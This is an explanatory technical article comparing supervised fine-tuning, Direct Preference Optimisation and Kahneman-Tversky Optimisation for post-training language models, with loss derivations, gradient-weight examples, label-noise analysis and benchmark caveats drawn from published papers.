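# Direct Preference Optimisation and Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation compared with supervised fine-tuning: where each method wins and loses

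## How language models are trained from examples and from judgements

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) are three ways to further train a language model that has already learned to predict text. SFT trains the model to reproduce example answers. DPO trains it on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and KTO trains it on single answers labelled good or bad. Developers use such methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, works through mathematics problems or answers questions using a document.

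A common rule of thumb is to use the preference methods, DPO and KTO, for structured reasoning and SFT for context-heavy question answering. Structured reasoning tasks, such as mathematics or formal logic, are solved through a chain of checkable steps. In context-heavy question answering, the answer must come from a text supplied with the question. Judging the rule requires knowing both the experimental results and what each experiment compared, which published tables do not always make obvious.

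### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

Any complete answer therefore has a probability too, even one that the model has never produced. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $\pi$ for the model:

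$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to "£", then 0.5 to "8", then 0.8 to the end marker. The answer "£8" then has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

Such products shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For "£8" the log-probability is −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer. Long answers have more negative terms, so a long correct answer can easily have a lower log-probability than a short wrong one. SFT, DPO and KTO all work by changing these log-probabilities.

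In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to raise the log-probability of each token that comes next in the text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more selective dataset. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the method of that name, defines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the same next-token prediction on data closer to the intended task, often instructions with suitable responses. SFT therefore changes the data but keeps the pretraining objective, while DPO and KTO change both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" as the umbrella term for everything after pretraining.

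### One prompt, three kinds of record

Take the prompt "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?" It can enter a training set in any of these forms:

| Form | Method | What the record holds besides the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | SFT | "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four groups at £2 cost £8." |
| Preference pair | DPO | Chosen: "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four groups at £2 cost £8." Rejected: "Twelve pens at £2 each cost £24." |
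| Binary label | KTO | "Twelve pens at £2 each cost £24." Label: undesirable |

A demonstration shows a model what to write but not what to avoid. A preference pair shows which of two answers is better, but both may be poor or both may be fine. A binary label marks a single answer as good or bad, so it doesn't require a second answer for comparison.

Pairs convert easily into the other two forms. The chosen answers alone can serve as demonstrations, and splitting each pair turns *n* pairs into 2*n* labelled answers, which is how Ethayarajh and colleagues prepared most of their data for KTO. They call this step naive, since it marks every rejected answer as undesirable when it may only have been second best. Building pairs from the other forms is harder, because a pair needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks rarely contains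 both.

The forms also differ in the human work they require. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that yes-or-no verdicts are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. For tasks with a definite answer, like the pens example, nobody needs to judge, because a program can compare the final number with the correct one.

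### How DPO and KTO arose

Both methods began as simplifications of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version Rafailov and colleagues describe, RLHF starts from a model trained with SFT. The developer samples two answers to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences so it can score any answer. The language model, called the policy in this setting, then generates new answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the policy close to its starting point.

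RLHF with PPO is computationally demanding because it involves several networks and the policy must keep generating text throughout training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives the compute used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, as 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Neither figure covers all the compute used in post-training.

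In Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues removed both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They expressed the preference loss directly in terms of the policy's probabilities and those of a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, so training is ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of preference pairs. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The researchers tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to later work.

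A year later, Ethayarajh and colleagues asked whether the data had to come in pairs. They had tried a simplified form of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on every model they tested except Llama-30B, the largest. They took this to suggest that labelling each answer good or bad might be enough, given the right loss function. They based theirs on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point, and named the method Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO). Lambert groups DPO and its successors as "direct alignment algorithms" because they take gradient steps on the preference data itself, without learning a separate reward model.

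### The usual order of training

The standard order is SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the learned reward model with a rule-based checker, such as one that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this sequence, with DPO as the preference-training step, as the Tülu 3 recipe, named after an open project at the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models follow it.

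Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3* that most open reasoning models of the time used only some of the training stages. OpenThoughts3 and s1 stopped after SFT, and SmolLM3 stopped after DPO.

The open models of 2026 vary more in their training stages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), from April, keeps preference training straight after SFT but combines a DPO loss on pairs with a classifier loss on answers labelled correct or incorrect. Four rounds of reinforcement learning follow. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report a different order in *Apertus 1.5*, from a Swiss public project, with two stages of SFT, then RLVR, then DPO. The smaller of their two models gets a short further stage to align it with the project's published charter. The outline of NVIDIA's later models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists no DPO. Lightning goes from SFT to RLVR, while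 Super adds RLHF and then distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger or more specialised teacher models.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, does not use DPO because its developers wanted the reward to act on answers from the model being trained, which researchers call on-policy data. A fixed preference dataset usually holds answers from elsewhere, or off-policy data. A developer can still use on-policy data with DPO by sampling new pairs from the current model before running DPO, as the Apertus team did for both of its models.

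KTO does not appear by name in any of these stage lists. The closest method is NVIDIA's classifier loss, which takes the same kind of label. KTO appears in research on narrower problems. For example, *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

Nearly every pipeline starts with SFT. The one clear exception is RL-Zero, an experimental line of Olmo 3. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes it as applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained model with no SFT. The popularity of SFT is weak evidence that it is indispensable, because few developers publish a run without it. Since SFT usually comes first, most published results for DPO are for DPO applied after SFT.

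### What a comparison compares

"DPO beats SFT" can be a claim about replacement, about addition or about the value of the rejected answers. Each needs its own experiment.

To test whether preference training can replace SFT, an experimenter trains one copy of a model with SFT and another with DPO or KTO, then compares them. Few clean experiments of this kind exist. Rafailov and colleagues always started DPO from a fine-tuned model, and where none existed, they made one by SFT on the chosen answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues came closer by running DPO and KTO both with and without SFT beforehand. The starting model can also confound the result. The Olmo 3 team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of pretraining, so a copy of that base model that skips SFT has still seen many demonstrations.

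It is easier to test whether preference training adds anything after SFT, by measuring an SFT model before and after further training with DPO or KTO. Most published numbers come from this kind of test. Ethayarajh and colleagues report scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, of 39.0 for SFT, 40.0 for DPO and 53.5 for KTO. The SFT score is the starting point, and the other two are for the same model after one more pass through a preference dataset, so the scores don't compare three rival methods. The 14.5-point gain is good evidence that KTO improved an SFT model, but it doesn't show whether KTO could have worked without one.

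A further training stage also adds data, so the model may have improved only because it saw new good answers, and more SFT on those answers might have done as well. To test this, researchers can run SFT on the chosen answers alone and compare it with DPO on the full pairs. Rafailov and colleagues included this control under the name Preferred-FT. On the Reddit summaries, it did not significantly improve on the SFT model, although DPO with the same pairs did much better. Ettinger and colleagues found a sharper contrast with Olmo 3, where more SFT on a stronger model's answers lowered performance but training on pairs built from such answers raised it. Of the three designs, only this comparison isolates what the rejected answers contribute, and many papers leave it out.

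### The recurring tests

| Test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level word problems in arithmetic, each needing a few steps |
| MATH | Competition problems from secondary school, in seven subject areas |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, much harder, with whole-number answers |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 23 varied tasks, many of them logic puzzles or multi-step deductions |
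| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions, each with a passage from Wikipedia |
| DROP | Questions on a passage that require counting, adding or sorting what it mentions |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests, where a language model judges the answers against a baseline model's |

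Only BoolQ and DROP supply a text to answer from. MMLU is also question answering, but it tests what the model already knows, so a result on MMLU is poor evidence about context-heavy tasks. The rule of thumb makes no clear prediction for DROP, because DROP requires both careful reading of the passage and arithmetic on its contents.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because papers use different test settings, so comparisons within one paper are much safer. Ethayarajh and colleagues put eight solved examples before each GSM8K question ("8-shot") and three before each BBH question. Ettinger and colleagues gave no examples on any test but let the model generate up to 32,768 tokens, which leaves room for very long reasoning.

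Small gaps call for caution even there. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviation of the scores for each test. The average was about 0.2 points on MMLU and 0.25 on MATH, but 0.9 on IFEval and 1.2 on AlpacaEval, so a one-point gain on AlpacaEval from a single run means little. MATH scores vary less, but they can already be close to the maximum. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 95.6 after SFT alone, so later stages could have added at most 4.4 points. AIME scores still differed between that model's training stages, but one year's exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. The Olmo team therefore averages 32 attempts at each problem.

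## What SFT, DPO and KTO each optimise

Each method lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model fits its training data badly. Training changes the model's parameters, written $\theta$, in small steps against the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The three losses look very different, but their gradients are all sums of the same kind of term. Each term is the gradient of an answer's log-probability multiplied by a number called the gradient weight, which sets how strongly a training step raises or lowers that answer's probability.

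One example serves for all three. Partway through training, two answers to the same prompt have these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −42 |
| Policy | −38 | −45 |
| Log-ratio | +2 | −3 |

The log-ratio is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Since training began, the chosen answer has become about 7 times as likely ($e^2$), and the rejected answer about 20 times less likely ($e^3$).

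### The SFT loss

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts $x$ and demonstrations $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset, and the sum runs over the $T$ tokens of a demonstration. If the chosen answer is the demonstration, its loss is 38. Training programs often show the average per token instead, which would be 0.95 for an answer of 40 tokens. The loss does not use the rejected answer or the reference model.

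The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

An SFT step raises the log-probability of every target token. Each token has the same gradient weight of 1, so a comma counts as much as a number the answer depends on.

SFT weights all target tokens equally, but its gradient pushes harder on those to which the model assigns lower probability. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score and then converts the scores to probabilities. If the target token has probability $p$, the SFT gradient pushes its score up by $1-p$, which is 0.1 for a target at 0.9 and 0.99 for a target at 0.01. This helps when an unlikely token is what the demonstration is meant to teach, but does harm when it is only one writer's odd choice of word.

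Several recent papers describe the same property in the language of reinforcement learning. Suppose that the model samples its own answers and gets a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration $y^*$ exactly and 0 for anything else. Suppose also that the update divides each reward by the probability of the sampled answer. As *GFT* (2026) shows, the average update is then the SFT update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

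*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) attributes SFT's over-concentration on unlikely tokens to the division by $\pi_\theta$, which it cancels by multiplying the loss by the model's own probability. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that SFT lacks a baseline. Reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers, so a problem that the model already solves every time adds little to the update, whereas SFT treats every demonstration as equally worth learning. The paper uses the model's current success rate as the baseline. The algebra in these papers is sound, but it only describes SFT, and experiments are needed to show whether different weights train a better model.

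### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective of RLHF, the average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ scores an answer and is averaged over the prompts in the dataset and the policy's answers to them. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over answers the policy produces, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A high β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

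For any given reward, the best policy has an exact formula. Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}\right]$$

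The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its total over all answers, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise then becomes the average over prompts of $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself:

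$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards answers that earn more reward. With β = 0.1, if one answer earns 0.1 more reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e$ (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model. An answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the best policy.

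Nobody can compute this policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So the reward of an answer is β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952, removes that term. It sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) at

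$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Since both answers share a prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. This is why DPO needs two answers to the same prompt.

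It remains to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and choose the parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That means minimising their negative log-probability, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. This is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right]$$

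In the example, with β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The logistic function turns this into 0.622, an implied 62% chance that people prefer the chosen answer. The loss is −log 0.622, about 0.474. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, the implied chance is 50% for every pair and the loss is 0.693.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function equals one of this form plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which doesn't affect the preferences or the best policy. Their proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

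The link to the RLHF objective is weaker on real data. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that if a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, the DPO loss is lowest when the quantity inside σ equals $\log(p/(1-p))$. With an 80–20 split and β = 0.1, the log-ratios should end up about 14 apart. If everyone agrees, the ideal gap is infinite for any β. A pair with a single label is equivalent to a unanimous one, so its loss always favours a wider gap, and the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model no longer sets a limit. Azar and colleagues raised this weakness in 2023 and proposed identity policy optimisation (IPO) as a remedy; *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes both. IPO uses a squared loss, which penalises gaps that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow.

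### What a DPO step does

The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\delta_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \delta_\theta\right], \qquad \delta_\theta = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $\delta_\theta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of this gap is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus that of the rejected answer's.

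Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with the same gradient weight on both. With β = 0.1, this weight starts at 0.05. It shrinks towards zero as the log-ratios come to rank the pair correctly, and grows towards 0.1 if they rank it incorrectly. In the example it is 0.1 × σ(−0.5), or about 0.038. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

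The gradient weight applies to every token of an answer, but the contributions of tokens in a shared opening cancel. In the earlier preference pair about the price of pens, both answers open with "Twelve pens". The model predicts those tokens from the same preceding text in both answers, so the upward and downward pushes on their probabilities are equal. DPO's update therefore starts where the answers diverge, while SFT would also train on the opening words.

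The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios. If both log-probabilities in the example fell by another 10, to −48 for the chosen answer and −55 for the rejected one, the SFT loss would rise from 38 to 48, but the DPO loss would stay at 0.474. The DPO loss therefore doesn't prevent both probabilities from falling, and researchers do observe the chosen answer's probability falling.

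### Prospect theory and the KTO loss

KTO has no second answer to compare with, so its loss measures each answer against a reference point, as prospect theory does with gains and losses. If an outcome $z$ differs from the reference point $z_0$ by $g = z - z_0$, its value to a person is

$$v(g) = \begin{cases} g^{\alpha} & \text{for a gain } (g \ge 0) \\ -\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss } (g < 0) \end{cases}$$

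Tversky and Kahneman estimated this function from people's choices between gambles, with median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. Because α is below 1, each further dollar adds less value than the one before. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size because λ is above 1. For example, winning $100 adds about 58 units of value, while losing $100 subtracts about 129.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The gamble is worth $60 on average, but most people would give it up for much less. Under the value function with the median settings, the price at which they would give it up is about $30.

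In KTO, the outcome is an answer's log-ratio instead of a sum of money. The exponent made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function, which also flattens out in both directions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\left(\beta(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\left(\beta(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

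The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies. β controls how quickly the value flattens out. The loss falls as the log-ratio rises above $z_0$ for a desirable answer, or drops below it for an undesirable one.

In the same example, with β = 0.1, $z_0$ = 1 and both λ equal to 1, the chosen answer, now labelled desirable, has a value of σ(0.1 × (2 − 1)) = 0.525 and a loss of 0.475. The rejected answer, labelled undesirable, has a value of σ(0.1 × (1 + 3)) = 0.599 and a loss of 0.401.

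The gradient for one answer is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\left(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad z = h_\theta(x,y) - z_0$$

with a minus sign for a desirable answer, whose probability the step raises, and a plus sign for an undesirable one. On a desirable answer KTO is therefore SFT with a variable weight. The weight is greatest when the log-ratio equals $z_0$, where it is β/4 with λ at 1, and it fades on both sides. In the example it is about 0.025 for the chosen answer and 0.024 for the rejected one.

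The two λ settings mainly correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that $\lambda_D$ times the number of desirable answers is 1 to 1.5 times as large as $\lambda_U$ times the number of undesirable ones. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U$ = 1, this gives a $\lambda_D$ of 10 to 15. *KTO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for its open-source implementation, gives a slightly narrower range of 1 to 4/3.

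With these settings, KTO retains little of prospect theory's loss aversion. Both λ are 1 by default, and the recommended range, if anything, weights gains more heavily, though Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting losses more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output. KTO also sets λ by whether an output is labelled desirable or undesirable, whereas in prospect theory λ applies to any outcome below the reference point. KTO does keep the theory's reference point and the flattening of its value curve.

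Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO fits the same framework as KTO, with the rejected answer's reward as its reference point and $\log\sigma$ as its value function. Unlike KTO's $\sigma$, $\log\sigma$ flattens only for gains. When they gave KTO this function, its score fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. This is evidence for the shape of KTO's loss on that dataset, but weak evidence that the shape works because it matches human psychology. The researchers expect people's value function for text to differ from the one for money.

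KTO leaves out the part of prospect theory that describes how people misjudge probabilities and overrate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues add this to DPO, KTO and GRPO by excluding tokens from the update when their probability under the policy has moved too far from their probability under the reference model. They argue that the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which engineers introduced to stabilise training, is a special case of this method. Their theory assumes that people misperceive a model's outputs as they misperceive gambles, but their experiments measure the resulting models' performance, not how people perceive probability.

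### Estimating the reference point

In principle, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. Measuring it would require sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead use the answers already in the batch but attach each one to the wrong prompt. With $m$ examples in a batch, prompt 1 gets answer 2, prompt 2 gets answer 3, and so on, and the last prompt gets answer 1. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative:

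$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1$$

If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the estimate is their average, 1. Using the matching answers would work badly, because people often picked them as clear examples of good or bad output, and training moves their log-ratios unusually far. The method needs at least two examples in a batch, and Hugging Face recommends at least four, because an average over very few pairs is a poor estimate.

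$z_0$ is meant to discount changes that have nothing to do with the prompt. Suppose the policy learns to write about groups of pens whatever the question. The pens answer then becomes more likely after unrelated prompts too, so $z_0$ rises along with the answer's own log-ratio, and the loss barely improves. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this forces the model to learn exactly what makes an answer good.

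Training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so it affects how much weight an answer gets in the gradient, but not whether a step makes that answer more or less likely. The effect is small unless $z_0$ is large. In the example, moving it from 1 to 0 changes the weight on the chosen answer by less than 1%. Yet in one of the researchers' experiments, setting it to zero throughout lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. Either the estimate of $z_0$ grew well beyond 1 in that experiment, or part of the drop was chance.

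*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends setting $z_0$ to zero only when the reference model has already had SFT on the same desirable answers, because the estimate soon approaches zero anyway. The paper's experiment did not meet this condition, since the starting model had learned from a different dataset.

KTO's single $z_0$ for the whole batch also cannot fully replace the second answer in a DPO pair. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which varies from prompt to prompt, cancels between the two answers in DPO but still affects the log-ratio in KTO. Two equally good answers to different prompts can therefore have different log-ratios even under the ideal policy.

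### Mislabelled answers and hard ones

The biggest difference between DPO and KTO shows up when the policy strongly disagrees with a label. Suppose that an annotator marks a wrong answer as good, and that training on other examples has already pushed its log-ratio down to −60. In the DPO dataset, the same answer is the chosen one in a pair whose other answer has a log-ratio of 0. These are the gradient weights on the answer marked good, with β = 0.1 and both λ at 1:

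| Situation | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, $z_0$ = 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Log-ratio −60, other answer 0, $z_0$ = 1 | 1 | 0.0998 | 0.0002 |
| Log-ratio +60, other answer 0, $z_0$ = 1 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

DPO and KTO both stop pushing up an answer whose probability has already risen far. But DPO gives the mislabelled answer almost its maximum weight of 0.1, while KTO gives it almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove more generally that an answer's KTO update goes to zero as its log-ratio goes to plus or minus infinity, a property called saturation.

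Saturation protects against labelling errors because a bad answer mislabelled as good usually resembles other bad answers. As training lowers the probability of those answers, it tends to lower the probability of the mislabelled one too, which reduces its influence on later updates.

Statistical theory adds a related argument. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which $\ell(u) + \ell(-u)$ is always the same constant $K$. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(u) = \sigma(-u)$, is one of them. If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the average loss becomes

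$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon K$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the loss with these errors is the original loss scaled down, plus a constant, so the same policy minimises both. DPO's loss lacks this property because its penalty for confidently disagreeing with a label has no upper limit.

Nishimori and colleagues tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs and using GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with reference answers. On the UltraFeedback dataset, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 60.3% to 55.5%, while the win rate with a sigmoid loss fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. The sigmoid loss was better even with the original labels, though those may also contain errors.

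They did not test KTO, but its loss has the same symmetry when $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$ and $z_0$ is constant. The argument then covers labelling errors that are equally common among good and bad answers. For pairs, Nishimori and colleagues prove that one-sided errors do no more harm than evenly spread ones, because swapping the two answers in a pair swaps its label. A single answer has nothing to swap with, so the guarantee does not carry over to KTO if users often give a thumbs-down to correct answers they dislike.

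Disagreement between annotators is a different problem from error, and DPO and KTO handle it differently. If 60% prefer $a$ to $b$ and β = 0.1, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of $a$ against $b$ by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model favoured $b$ by more than about 58 to 1, the policy still produces $b$ more often, even though most annotators prefer $a$. The ideal KTO policy with equal λ produces only $a$. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage of KTO, and it is one when the majority is right and the rest are mistaken. On matters of taste, however, KTO treats a 60–40 split as unanimous and loses information that DPO keeps.

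Because of saturation, the loss treats a correct answer that the policy has moved away from the same way as a mislabelled one. If a correct solution differs from common wrong ones in a single step, its probability may fall along with theirs, and KTO then does almost nothing to raise it again. Saturation depends on how far the policy has moved during training, not on how difficult the example is. A correct answer that is very unlikely under the reference model still starts with a log-ratio of 0 and gets the full weight.

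Long answers are more likely to reach a very negative log-ratio, because the log-ratio is summed over tokens. A 600-token solution has a log-ratio of about −60 if each token is about 10% less likely than under the reference model. This is a reason for caution about using KTO on long chains of reasoning, where many correct answers may have log-ratios this low.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) hypothesises that KTO's performance dropped in its experiments because updates on earlier data lower the probability of good answers that come later in the epoch, so their gradient has nearly vanished by the time training reaches them. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), reports unstable rewards and gradients with KTO. It suggests that $z_0$ may make the loss saturate in the wrong places, and proposes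 a modified loss, KTO-S.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underfitting and recommend a lower β and more passes through the data. With β = 0.01, the weight on the answer at −60 rises to 0.0023, which is ten times its previous value and over 90% of the maximum for that β. The mislabelled answers regain the same amount of influence.

### What zero loss demands

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) compare SFT and DPO by asking which policies would bring each loss to zero. Their example has one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset holds a single pair, in which $y_1$ is chosen and $y_2$ is rejected, and $y_3$ is unjudged.

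| | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Policy with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One policy with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The SFT loss is zero only if the chosen answer $y_1$ has probability 1. The DPO loss approaches zero whenever the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to that of $y_1$ approaches zero, even if the probability of $y_1$ has dropped from 0.3 to 0.2. The DPO loss is also zero for the SFT solution and for any other split of the probability between $y_1$ and $y_3$. The starting point and the way the model generalises from one answer to another determine which of these policies training approaches.

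The second policy's log-ratios also imply a slightly higher reward for $y_3$ than for $y_1$, by about 0.09 when β = 0.1, although no annotator judged $y_3$ to be better.

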